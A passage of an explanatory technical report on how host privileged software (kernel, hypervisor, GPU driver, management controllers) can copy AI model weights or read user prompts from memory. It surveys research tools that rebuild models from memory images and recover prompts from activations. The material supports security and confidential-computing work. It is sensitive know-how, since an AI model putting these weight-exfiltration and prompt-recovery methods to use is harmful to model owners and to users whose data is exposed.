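# How privileged software can read or alter AI models in memory without a trusted execution environment

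## What is in memory when a model runs, and which software can reach it?

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture that specifies how to multiply and add them. Training fixes the weights. To answer a request, a server loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers and carries out the calculations. This is called inference. Most of the arithmetic takes place on graphics processors (GPUs), which are accelerator cards inside the server with their own fast memory. The server also has an ordinary processor, main memory, network cards and an operating system.

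A server that runs an AI model also runs software that manages memory for its other programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides which program may use which part of memory. On a rented machine, a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical server, divides memory among whole operating systems. This software is privileged, meaning it can read and change the memory of the programs it manages, including one running an AI model. Administrators have relied on this access for decades, for instance to debug programs and to move running virtual machines between servers. Because the model's weights are complete in memory, software that can read them can copy the whole set. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that for many AI companies the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who obtained it could serve or adapt it at negligible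 cost.

### Why encryption ends when the model loads

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory, while a program works on it). Ordinary encryption covers only the first two. A company can keep its weights file encrypted on disk, and users can send their prompts over encrypted connections, but the server has to decrypt both before the model can run on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the matrix multiplications need direct access to the values of the inputs and weights, and that they yield direct access to the outputs. A processor that multiplied two conventionally encrypted numbers would produce nonsense. Once the server has decrypted the weights into memory, the encryption protects only the copy on the disk.

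In principle, fully homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by letting a server add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. When the user decrypts the result, it matches what the same calculation would have given on unencrypted numbers. CKKS, a version well suited to neural networks, supports only addition, multiplication and the rotation of a packed list of numbers. Every other function in the network has to be approximated by a polynomial, and each encrypted value can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server must run a slow refresh.

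Running a model under encryption takes far more memory and time than running it unencrypted. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that an encrypted run of Llama-3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, needs 112 terabytes of memory, while the plain weights take 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. The Cerium system compresses the requirement about a hundredfold and takes 43 seconds to process the prompt before the first word of the answer can appear. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different encrypted algorithm for the same model and reduces this time to 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, with a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). For comparison, a single H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read the unencrypted weights once in about 5 milliseconds.

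Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The newer timings don't change that judgment, because the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Even a fast version of this kind of system would leave the weights open to copying and alteration, because the server holds them in plaintext in the setting that Jayashankar and colleagues assume. The encryption covers the user's query and whatever the server computes from it, and nothing in the scheme proves that the server ran the right model.

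### What the memory holds

During inference, memory holds the weights and four kinds of temporary data: the prompt, activations, the KV cache and the output. The prompt consists of the user's text and whatever the application adds to it, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents or the earlier part of a conversation. As the model processes the prompt, each layer produces activations, which are intermediate numbers that the next layer takes as input. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the server keeps some of the intermediate numbers in the KV cache, which holds two lists per layer for each earlier token (its "keys" and "values"). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the prompt, the generated tokens,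 the KV cache and the weights as plaintext in host memory and on the links between components, where a sufficiently privileged party can read them.

During training, the server's memory also holds batches of training data and a gradient for each weight, a number that shows in which direction and how strongly to change the weight. It also holds the optimizer's state, which for the widely used optimizer Adam includes two running averages per weight. In a common arrangement, each weight then takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two averages.

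The table gives sizes for an example model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. In this model, 8,192 activations per token pass from layer to layer, and each layer stores keys and values for 8 "heads" of 128 numbers each.

| Data | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Prompt of 8,192 tokens | 8,192 token numbers × 4 bytes | 33 KB |
| Activations between two layers, per token | 8,192 × 2 bytes | 16 KB |
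| KV cache, per token | 2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 × 2 bytes | 327,680 bytes |
| KV cache for 8,192 tokens | 327,680 bytes × 8,192 | 2.7 GB |
| Training with Adam, before activations and data | 70 billion × 16 bytes | 1.1 TB |

An NVIDIA B200, on which Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory, can hold these weights and the caches of perhaps fifteen such conversations. An operator using 80 GB cards has to split the model over at least two, and the training state would need at least seven B200s. The weights are about four million times as large as a long prompt, so a thief has to move far more data to steal the model than to steal a user's question, which would fit in a short email.

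The data also differ in how long they stay in memory. Jain and colleagues note that weights change continually during training and are kept on a few closely managed clusters, whereas for inference the operator copies the finished weights to many machines and leaves them there. At startup, the weights move from main memory to GPU memory over PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its add-in cards. They stay in GPU memory, in large contiguous blocks, for as long as the service runs. Each request sends smaller amounts of data over the same link, with inputs going to the GPU and chosen tokens coming back. When several NVIDIA GPUs share one model, they usually exchange activations over a separate link, NVLink. On an ordinary server, all these transfers are unencrypted, and in the usual setup both weights and prompts pass through main memory at least once.

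### How the kernel and the hypervisor control memory

Each process (one running program) uses virtual addresses, which a set of page tables translates into physical ones, typically in blocks, or pages, of 4 kilobytes. As the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes, the processor passes a virtual address to its memory management unit, which looks up the matching entry. The entry contains the number of a physical page and bits that specify what the process may do with it. If the entry is missing or the bits forbid the access, the unit raises a fault and the processor switches to kernel code, which usually terminates a program that tried to access memory outside its own. Each process has its own tables, with no entries that lead to another process's private pages, so two programs on one server normally cannot read each other's memory.

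All of this depends on the kernel, which writes the tables. The kernel could add its own entry for any page that holds part of a model, but it rarely needs to. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Management* describes a "direct mapping of all physical memory" that Linux on x86 processors keeps in the kernel's own address range. Through that mapping, kernel code can reach any ordinary page of main memory by adding an offset to the page's physical address. The program that owns the page receives no fault or notice, since its own tables have not changed.

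Root processes and device drivers share this reach. Root processes run with full administrator rights. They do not write page tables themselves, but unless the system has extra restrictions, the kernel lets them inspect another process's memory or load new code into the kernel. Device drivers usually run as part of the kernel. The GPU driver matters most for AI because the GPU has its own page tables, which the driver sets up to keep programs' data apart. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports a demonstration in which attackers corrupted these tables using Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. They gained read and write access to the GPU's memory and then to the host's main memory, access that a GPU driver already has.

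A hypervisor adds a second layer of address translation. Inside a guest (a virtual machine), the guest's kernel keeps page tables for its own processes, but the hardware translates the "physical" addresses in them again, using tables that the hypervisor controls. The host, meaning the physical server with its own system software, can therefore find and access any page the guest uses. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, states that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data". Locking down a rented virtual machine, removing every other user and encrypting its disk do not restrict this access.

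### Devices that read memory for themselves

Page tables control the processor's access to memory, but a GPU, network card or storage controller can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without going through the processor. Fast servers need DMA because the processor would otherwise have to copy every byte of a 140 GB model to the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*, which covers giving programs and guests access to devices, describes DMA as by far the most critical aspect of a secure set-up, because a device with unrestricted access to memory poses the greatest risk to the integrity of the whole system.

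The IOMMU is hardware that restricts devices' access to memory, roughly as the memory management unit does for processes. It translates the addresses a device uses and blocks those outside the device's allotted range. This makes it reasonably safe for a host to assign a whole GPU to one guest. The guest's driver then controls the card directly, and the card can reach only that guest's memory.

The IOMMU's protection has gaps. Several functions on one card may have private paths between them, and some PCIe bridges redirect traffic before it reaches the IOMMU, so Linux treats devices that it cannot isolate from one another as a single group. Linux can also run devices with no IOMMU, under a setting whose name includes the word "unsafe". On some machines the administrator must enable the IOMMU in the firmware settings, and Sims lists this step among the mitigations in *New Rowhammer attack can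 grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. Because the host's kernel programs the IOMMU, the unit can defend the host against a rogue device, or one guest against another guest's device, but it cannot defend a guest against the host.

Some newer machines also weaken the separation between CPU and GPU memory. On most servers, the driver manages GPU memory, which sits across the PCIe link from the CPU. NVIDIA's GH200, GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin systems connect the CPU and GPU so closely that each can address the other's memory directly, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms*. *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024) reports that on the GH200 (Grace Hopper), memory that a program allocates in the ordinary way can use a single system-wide page table shared by the CPU and GPU.

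A driver setting determines whether the operating system or the NVIDIA driver manages the GPU's share of memory. In the first mode, the operating system treats GPU memory as part of its general pool and may put cached files there. NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* (2025) gave this mode as the general default, but the company has since announced a change to the driver-managed mode with its R615 driver. The driver-managed mode prevents the operating system from using GPU memory by accident, but it does not stop privileged software from reaching that memory, because the driver is part of the kernel.

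### Firmware and the management computers

Firmware runs below the kernel and the hypervisor. It is the code on the server's circuit boards that starts the machine and loads the operating system. The firmware and hardware are assumed to be trustworthy in the usual Linux threat model, as Reshetova and Bilbao describe it. Anyone who can rewrite the firmware can influence everything that starts after it.

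Two other computers in the same chassis may have that kind of influence. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that lets administrators restart, repair and update the machine remotely, even when its main processor is off. Testers at NVIDIA examined a BMC that could read and write the chip holding the host's firmware settings, and they used it to disable Secure Boot, the check that only approved software starts. Such a BMC can reach the model indirectly, by changing what the server runs at its next boot.

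A data processing unit (DPU) is a programmable network card with its own processor and operating system. Cloud companies use DPUs to take networking and storage work off the main processor. A DPU can have more direct access to the model than a BMC does, because it sits on PCIe and can use DMA. Researchers at the security firm Eclypsium found that an attacker with access to the DPU can read and modify code and data in the server's memory, according to *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The attack works only when certain protections are off, and an NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that strong memory access protections can block it. A DPU's access to memory therefore depends heavily on the server's configuration, unlike the kernel's.

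### The three parties, and what a trusted execution environment is

Whether this access is a threat depends on who controls the privileged software and whose secrets are in memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner is usually the organisation that trained or adapted the model. The data owner supplies the inputs and receives the outputs. The operator runs the physical server and may be a cloud company or a customer with its own machines.

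The model owner has most to fear from the operator, who could copy the weights. The data owner has to worry about both the operator, who could read prompts and answers out of memory, and the model owner, whose program handles the text and could log it. A data owner may also fear that somebody has altered or replaced the model, so that the answers are wrong in ways the user cannot see. The access is partly a liability for the operator, because as long as it exists, the operator cannot convince the other two that their secrets are safe from its staff or from an intruder who has taken over its systems. Reshetova and Bilbao note that distrust of the host need not imply malice. Host software is large and offers many points of attack, so there is value in having to trust less of it.

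One organisation often plays two of these roles, and the combination affects whose data or weights are exposed. When an AI company serves its own model from rented servers, the cloud company's privileged software can reach both the weights and the users' data. When a bank runs a licensed model on its own machines, it keeps its data to itself, but its kernel and hypervisor can reach the model owner's weights. A hospital that rents a GPU to run a freely downloadable model doesn't need to protect the weights from theft, but its prompts contain patients' records, and it has a reason to care whether the model is the one it chose.

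A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory even the host's privileged software cannot read. In the version that Asad and Grunseid describe, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never have, and the hardware detects tampering with the contents. This version also includes attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement, in effect a fingerprint, of the software present at launch. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a remote party can check what is running before it sends a prompt or the key to a set of weights. A virtual machine protected in this way is called a confidential VM. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main processor features for it, and recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can extend the protection to the card. The host still allocates processor time and memory, and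 can withdraw them at any time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that software alone cannot provide the same isolation, because if one kernel module walls off a process, another can disable or bypass it.

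## How can privileged software copy a model's weights out of memory?

To copy a model out of memory, an attacker has to obtain the bytes that make up the weights and then turn them back into a model that runs. On a server without a TEE, privileged software can obtain the bytes with features that administrators use every day. Rebuilding the model takes more skill, because GPU memory holds the weights as long runs of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have automated this step for small models, and one team reports success with language models of up to 8 billion weights.

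### Reading a process from the operating system

Operating systems provide debugging interfaces so that programmers can inspect running programs for faults. The Linux kernel can let one process attach to another, pause it, and read or write its memory. A related interface presents a process's memory as a file and lists which address ranges hold the program's code, its data and the files it has mapped, so software reading the memory can pick out the few ranges it needs. Linux normally lets users inspect only their own programs, and many distributions restrict this further, but root is usually exempt.

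Many companies run their AI software in containers, but root on the host can still inspect the programs in any container on the machine. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel.

Kernel code can skip the debugging interface and read any page through the kernel's direct mapping of physical memory while the program keeps running. Forensic investigators use this access to take memory images. LiME, a kernel module they often use on Linux, copies the machine's entire main memory, including that of every running process. Copying takes time, so the image mixes pages from slightly different moments. Investigators call this smear, and it can leave pointers (stored addresses) that lead to the wrong data. It does little harm to a copy of a model in service, because the weights don't change during copying.

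### Reading a guest from the hypervisor

On a Linux host, a guest's main memory is usually one large block in the address space of an ordinary process. Root on the host can read that block through the same interfaces it uses for any other program, without running anything in the guest.

Cloud companies also have routine features that copy guest memory in bulk. A snapshot saves a virtual machine's state, including every page of its memory, to a file on the host so that the operator can resume it later. If the guest had decrypted weights or encryption keys in main memory at that moment, the file contains them. Live migration moves a running guest to another server, so whoever controls that server receives a full copy of the guest's memory. The hypervisor sends the pages over the network while the guest keeps running, resends any that change, and then briefly pauses the guest to transfer the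 rest.

Working out what a guest was doing with the raw bytes in a snapshot is called introspection. Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum introduced the technique as a defence in their 2003 paper, *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. They moved the intrusion detector out of the guest and into the hypervisor, where malware in the guest could not switch it off. So that the detector could interpret raw memory, they built in information about how the guest's operating system arranges its data. With that information, a program on the host can find the guest's list of running processes, pick one, follow its page tables and read its memory as the process itself would. An operator can use the same method to find the process that serves a model.

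### Reading GPU memory

A running model's weights are often on the GPU, so an image of main memory won't include them. Privileged software can copy them in several ways, most directly through the GPU driver.

Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* that an attacker with full control of the host's software could defeat PixelVault, an earlier design meant to withstand such an attacker. PixelVault kept a master encryption key in the GPU's registers, the small storage cells inside its processing units. The kernel driver controls the card completely, and root could attach a debugger to any running GPU program and read its registers, in some conditions even after the program had ended. In another test, a program searched the GPU's physical memory for the code of a running GPU program and found it in 3.1 seconds. The NVIDIA cards in these tests are now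 more than ten years old, but on an ordinary server the driver still sets up the GPU's page tables.

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, built on NVIDIA's official driver, that copies out the memory of more recent GPUs. The copies included the GPU's page tables, one set for each running program, so the researchers could find the physical address for any virtual address. The driver generally placed code and data in 2 MB pages. At that size, the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would fill about 67,000 pages.

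Zhang and colleagues built this tool to study address translation and did not use it to steal models. Jain and colleagues cite their work as proof that an attacker can copy data out of GPU memory at high speed, but the theft Zhang and colleagues demonstrate uses a covert channel between two partitions of one card. The channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side and carries about 31 kilobits per second, so sending 140 GB would take more than a year. The memory-copying tool is not limited to that rate, but it needs control of the driver.

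NVIDIA also supplies features that perform some of the steps needed to copy a model's weights. Its GPU debugger can write a program's GPU memory to a file. Recent drivers can suspend a GPU program and move its data into main memory, so that an administrator can save a long job and resume it later.

A second route is to have the processor read the GPU's memory directly over the PCIe link. Each PCIe card is assigned ranges of the server's physical addresses, and when the processor reads an address in one of these ranges, the card responds instead of main memory. envytools' *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU*, which covers NVIDIA cards, describes the range that holds the card's control registers, including the switches that turn its engines off. Another range is a window into the GPU's memory. On many older cards this window covers only 256 MB at a time, so software has to move it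 to reach the rest, while on data-centre cards it can be large enough for the whole memory. The kernel controls access to these addresses and can use them itself. Reading through the window with the processor is slow compared with DMA, which matters more for 140 GB of weights than for a few selected pages.

The weights are also exposed in main memory before they reach the GPU. A typical server places the decrypted weights in staging buffers, which the kernel keeps at fixed physical addresses so that the GPU can fetch the data by DMA. Privileged software can monitor these buffers during startup and copy the model piece by piece. This may be easier than reading the GPU's memory afterwards, because the loading program handles each block of weights together with its name and shape.

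Copies of the weights can stay in main memory after loading. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory, so an unencrypted weights file may remain there until something else needs the space. This cached copy is also readable if the kernel decrypts the disk, but it stays encrypted if the serving program does the decryption. Some serving software also keeps idle models in main memory so that it can reload them quickly. A server that loads weights directly from storage to the GPU avoids the staging buffers.

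The driver keeps another set of shared buffers for as long as it runs. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes these as areas of main memory that the driver and the GPU use to exchange messages. The IOMMU can confine the GPU to this driver memory, but the kernel can still read the buffers.

### What the host can read when a guest has its own GPU

When a cloud company assigns a whole GPU to one guest, the host's driver doesn't run the card, but the hypervisor can still read the guest's main memory. That memory includes the record that the framework (the software library used to build and run the model, such as PyTorch) keeps of the model's layers, their shapes and where their weights are stored on the card. The hypervisor can also read the staging buffers while the model loads.

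When a GPU is assigned to a guest, its memory is harder for the host to read. An ordinary snapshot doesn't include it, and hypervisors generally block migration of the guest unless the card and its driver can save their state. The guest's driver sends commands to the card without going through the hypervisor. It also manages the GPU's page tables, so the host has no ready-made record of where data is stored in GPU memory.

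The host can get around this. It controls the addresses of the card's memory window, so it can open the window for itself, or take away the guest's direct access and intercept each read and write. It can also write to the guest's main memory, so it can take over the guest's driver and make it copy the weights back. None of the recovery experiments described below used these methods, so the evidence for a GPU assigned to a guest is weaker than for a GPU that the attacker's own driver controls. When the operator divides one card among several guests in software, the host usually runs part of the driver itself, which again gives it the driver's access.

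### Turning bytes back into a model

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, were the first to fully reconstruct a model from captured data. Instead of reading memory, they recorded traffic on the PCIe link with a hardware analyser placed between the host and the GPU. The attacker they considered was a customer who buys a device containing a company's model and can open the case. The traffic contained millions of packets, often out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them were useful.

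The researchers first ran models they already knew and noted which GPU program each type of layer used, so that they could interpret the packets. They then recorded an unknown model as it processed one image, put the packets in order, recognised the layers from their GPU programs and extracted the weights. They rebuilt three image classifiers (a small digit reader, a VGG and a ResNet) on three NVIDIA consumer cards, in 5 to 17 minutes each. The copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals on test sets of 10,000 images.

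Hermes required a physical attack, but the data that crosses the link also passes through software on the host. Jain and colleagues had no bus analyser when they repeated the experiment, so they recorded the transfers inside PyTorch and NVIDIA's software and generated the matching traffic from that record. They too recovered a small classifier without loss.

A memory image contains more information than bus traffic does, because the framework keeps its own description of the model in main memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a forensic tool that uses this description to recover a model from a memory image. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has crashed after misreading a sign. Its model has continued to learn on the road, so the manufacturer's stored copy no longer matches it, and the investigators need the version in the car's memory. A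 thief could use the same method to copy a model's weights.

AiP starts with one image of main memory and one of GPU memory. It searches the kernel's list of processes for the Python program that runs the model. Python's garbage collector keeps a record of the program's objects so that it can free unused ones, and AiP searches that record for an object with the features of a neural network. This object is the root of a tree that contains the model's layers, each with a name, a type and a shape.

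AiP must then match each layer to its weights, which frameworks store in multidimensional arrays of numbers called tensors. In PyTorch, AiP could follow pointers from the model object to the tensors. In TensorFlow, some of these links are missing, so AiP searches the program's memory for tensors that fit the layer's description and discards any that have broken pointers or that the program has already released. For one model's first layer, which had 864 weights in a 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 tensor, AiP found three candidates and ruled out two.

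AiP can't recover the weights from GPU memory alone, because the frameworks store only consecutive plain buffers of numbers there, with nothing to mark where a tensor begins or ends. Each tensor's record in main memory gives its starting address and shape, which AiP uses to calculate how many numbers to read. The tool then builds an empty model with the same layers on another computer and fills in the weights, because the old pointers are not valid on the new machine.

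Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five types of model in each of six framework versions (TensorFlow 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, and PyTorch 1.6, 1.10 and 1.11). The models were trained on three public datasets, LISA (traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and IMDB (film reviews). AiP recovered all the layers and weights of all 30 models, and each copy scored the same as its original. The 100% figure refers to this match, not to the models' accuracy; one classifier was right 72.1% of the time both before and after recovery. Recovery took one to eleven minutes for PyTorch models and 17 minutes to six hours for TensorFlow models.

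The method also worked during training. The researchers took ten pairs of images at five-minute intervals from each of two models whose weights were changing, and every recovered copy performed like the model did when the images were taken.

These models were small: the largest had 94.6 million weights, about 1/740 as many as a 70-billion-weight model. All of them ran on a single consumer GPU in a server with 16 GB of main memory. The researchers copied the GPU's memory with the debugger feature mentioned above, which stops the program, and a company would probably notice if its service stopped. The tool also needs definitions of how each framework version lays out its data, though supporting another version took only three to five extra definitions. The tutorial *Memory Forensics on ML Processes* outlines how to build a similar tool for PyTorch 2.0 with free forensic software.

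### Recovering the model's code

Weights and layer shapes are enough to rebuild a model made of standard parts. But many companies modify their models, and rebuilding a custom layer also requires the code that defines how it uses its weights. The second tool from the same research group recovers this code. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented it in *Achieving Zen* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

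Python compiles a program into bytecode, a compact list of instructions, and keeps it in memory while the program runs. Zen collects these instructions and identifies which ones belong to the model. In one example, a modified object detector for a drone, memory contained 59,054 functions, of which 342 belonged to the model. Zen then compares the model's structure and code with a library of known open models to find the one it most likely came from. An investigator can install that base model, since Zen downloads nothing itself, and use Zen to patch it with the differences. For the drone's detector, Zen identified YOLOv5 as the base and found nine added classes (units of code), eight added functions and three changed ones.

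The test set had 21 models in seven families: three generations of the YOLO object detector, ResNet, MobileNetV2, Llama 2 and the small language model nanoGPT. Each family had a base model and two modified versions. Zen matched all 21 to the right base and got them all to run again, including one in which 83.3% of the functions differed from the base model. Seven of the 21 were the base models in Zen's library, so the 14 modified versions are the harder test. For 13 of those 14, the weights and structure alone would not have been enough to run the model in a standard exchange format.

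Zen's largest model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 85 times as many as AiP's largest. The evidence that Zen recovered it correctly is weaker than for the image models. For those, Oygenblik and colleagues compared accuracy before and after recovery, and the scores were identical. For the Llama models, they gave the recovered copy 100 text samples and checked by hand that its output was reasonable and took account of the context. A copy with some damaged weights might pass this check. The paper also describes capturing only main memory, although the models ran on a server with an NVIDIA A6000 card. It therefore does not clearly show that anyone has read 8 billion weights out of GPU memory and reassembled them.

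Zen requires a known base model to work from, and an AI company that designs its own architecture may not have used one. The tool is also built for Python programs that use a common framework. The researchers think the approach would work on C++ programs, but they have not built a C++ version.

### Large language models on many GPUs

The largest language models differ from these test cases in size, how the server divides them up, how it stores their weights and the software that runs them. None of the experiments above rebuilt a model spread over several GPUs, and none is reported to have rebuilt quantised weights, which are rounded to save memory.

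In the closest test on raw GPU memory, Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model, or 16 of its layers, in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had a correct answer to check against. The attacker could not read the framework's records in main memory, so they had to try different orders for the memory blocks until the output was right. An attacker who controls the kernel would have those records and would not need to guess the order.

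Splitting a model across GPUs makes more work for the attacker, but the pieces fit together by a fixed rule. In a model with 70 billion weights, a typical matrix for one part of a layer has 8,192 × 28,672 weights. With eight GPUs, each might hold 8,192 × 3,584 of them, or 59 MB. The serving software cuts some matrices by columns and others by rows, and often joins several small matrices into a larger one. It usually runs a separate process for each GPU, so a tool like AiP would have to examine eight processes and eight GPU memories, then put the slices side by side. If the model is spread over several servers, the attacker needs privileged access to all of them. Companies often run many copies of the same model, but the attacker needs only one complete copy.

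Quantisation changes how the bytes represent the weights. A common scheme stores each weight as a 4-bit integer *q* and gives each group of, say, 128 weights a shared scale *s* and offset *z*. The server recovers an approximate weight as *w* = *s* × (*q* − *z*). With *s* = 0.02, *z* = 8 and *q* = 11, the weight is 0.06. AiP checks that the number of floating-point values in a buffer matches the shape of the layer, and this check would fail on packed 4-bit integers unless the tool were extended to handle that format. Some GPU programs also rearrange the weights in memory to read them faster.

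Quantisation also helps a thief by shrinking the weights of the example model from 140 GB to about 36 GB, including a 16-bit scale for each group. The stolen copy would answer as well as the service, since both use the same rounded weights, but it would be a worse starting point for further training than the original weights.

Custom software could be the bigger obstacle. Some companies compile their models into a form that runs without Python, and then the objects that AiP and Zen look for may not exist. A compiled program still has to keep track of its model somewhere. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues examined phone apps built on llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that runs language models. They found the model type, number of layers and quantisation format in the apps' memory. They took the weights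 from the model file on the phone, so their work doesn't test whether weights can be recovered from memory.

All of these difficulties are greater for a forensic investigator, who may have only a memory image, than for an attacker with root access to a working server. The attacker can usually copy the serving software and its configuration files from the same machine. That software already contains the rules for splitting, packing and arranging the weights, so the attacker doesn't have to work them out from the bytes. The attacker may even be able to leave the weights in that format and run them with the stolen software on similar GPUs. An attacker who controls the process can also have the framework list its tensors by name.

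The amount of data is a modest obstacle inside the server. Jain and colleagues put the time to copy 48 GB off a card at about 45 seconds. Getting the data out of the building unnoticed is a separate problem. An unusual memory layout protects the weights only if the attacker lacks the software that reads it, and an ordinary server stores that software with the weights.

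## What can be learned from activations, caches and training data in memory?

Someone who can read all of a server's memory can read users' requests and the model's answers directly. The serving program keeps each decrypted request in main memory, first as ordinary text and then as token numbers, which an intruder can turn back into text using the vocabulary that comes with the model. Answers pass through the same memory, first as token numbers and then as text. Programs seldom erase memory when they release it, so parts of a conversation can remain after the request has ended.

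Activations and KV caches matter more to an attacker who can see only part of the system. If the processor runs a confidential VM but the GPU has no protection, the attacker can't read the text but can read the activations sent to the GPU. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that caches can take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so busy services deliberately keep them outside the protected area, in ordinary memory or storage that the cloud company can read. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider models whose layers run on several organisations' machines, which pass activations to one another.

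In all these cases, the user's privacy depends on whether anyone can reconstruct the words from the intermediate numbers. Many engineers assumed this was impossible beyond the first few layers, because each layer mixes information from many tokens.

### Why activations identify the prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the usual type of language model, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. For any two prompts, the distance between the resulting activations is a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly chosen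 starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and ordinary training does not move them into it.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran 100,000 prompts through real models. They compared the activations of about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. The threshold for counting as identical was 0.000001.

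### Recovering text one token at a time

The same paper presents SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from activations. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. It relies on these models being causal, meaning that the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the ones before it.

Only one token is unknown at the first position, so SipIt runs a copy of the model on candidate tokens until one produces activations that match those observed. It then does the same at the second position, where only the second token is still unknown, and continues through the prompt. For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, this takes at most *T* × *V* trials. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 128,000 needs at most 2.56 million trials, while guessing the whole prompt at once could take 128,000 to the power of 20.

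In practice, SipIt needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to try promising candidates first. With Llama-3.1-8B, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 270 candidates.

In tests on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so the method does not depend on the text making sense. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 prompts, each 10 tokens long, from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, taking on average 112 and 549 seconds respectively. All these prompts were far shorter than a typical document.

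SipIt can tolerate some error in the observed activations. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. If the error is less than Δ/2, the observed activations are still closest to those of the right token, so the search is certain to succeed. Quantising the weights gives little protection, because an attacker with the same quantised weights reproduces the same rounding. In the researchers' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights even increased the distance between the activations of the closest prompts.

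The algorithm needs the full sequence of activations. In principle, the last token's activations alone identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient way to recover the prompt from them.

### Recovering a whole prompt at once

Dong and colleagues search for all the tokens at once. Their attack starts with placeholder input vectors, runs them through the model's early layers and measures how far the result is from the observed activations. It adjusts the vectors to reduce that distance, repeats the process thousands of times, and then picks the real token closest to each vector. At deep layers the adjustments become unstable, so a second version restricts the search to combinations of about 4,000 basic directions.

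The researchers score the result with F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered. On prompts of up to 63 tokens in Llama-2-7B, the attacks' scores fell with depth, from 88 out of 100 at layer 2 to 75 at layer 24 and 56 at layer 32, the last. The attacks recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a score of 87. They scored 88 on a set of mental-health questions in Llama-3.3-70B, but took seven times as long and needed ten times as much memory as on the smaller model.

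The errors are often near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", or stray words from other languages. A reader can follow most of the recovered text, but a name or a dose could be wrong even when the score is high.

Dong and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacks the weights but can feed texts to the model and see the activations. This attacker trains a second model to translate activations into text. The translator exactly reproduced 61% of short prompts similar to its training examples. It did much worse on unfamiliar material, and a translator trained on general conversation produced no meaningful text from long programming prompts.

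Simple defences did not work well. Quantising the model to 4 or 8 bits left recovery almost unchanged. Adding a small amount of noise to the input vectors hardly affected the attack, but pushed the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, below 40%. More noise stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

### Recovering text from a KV cache

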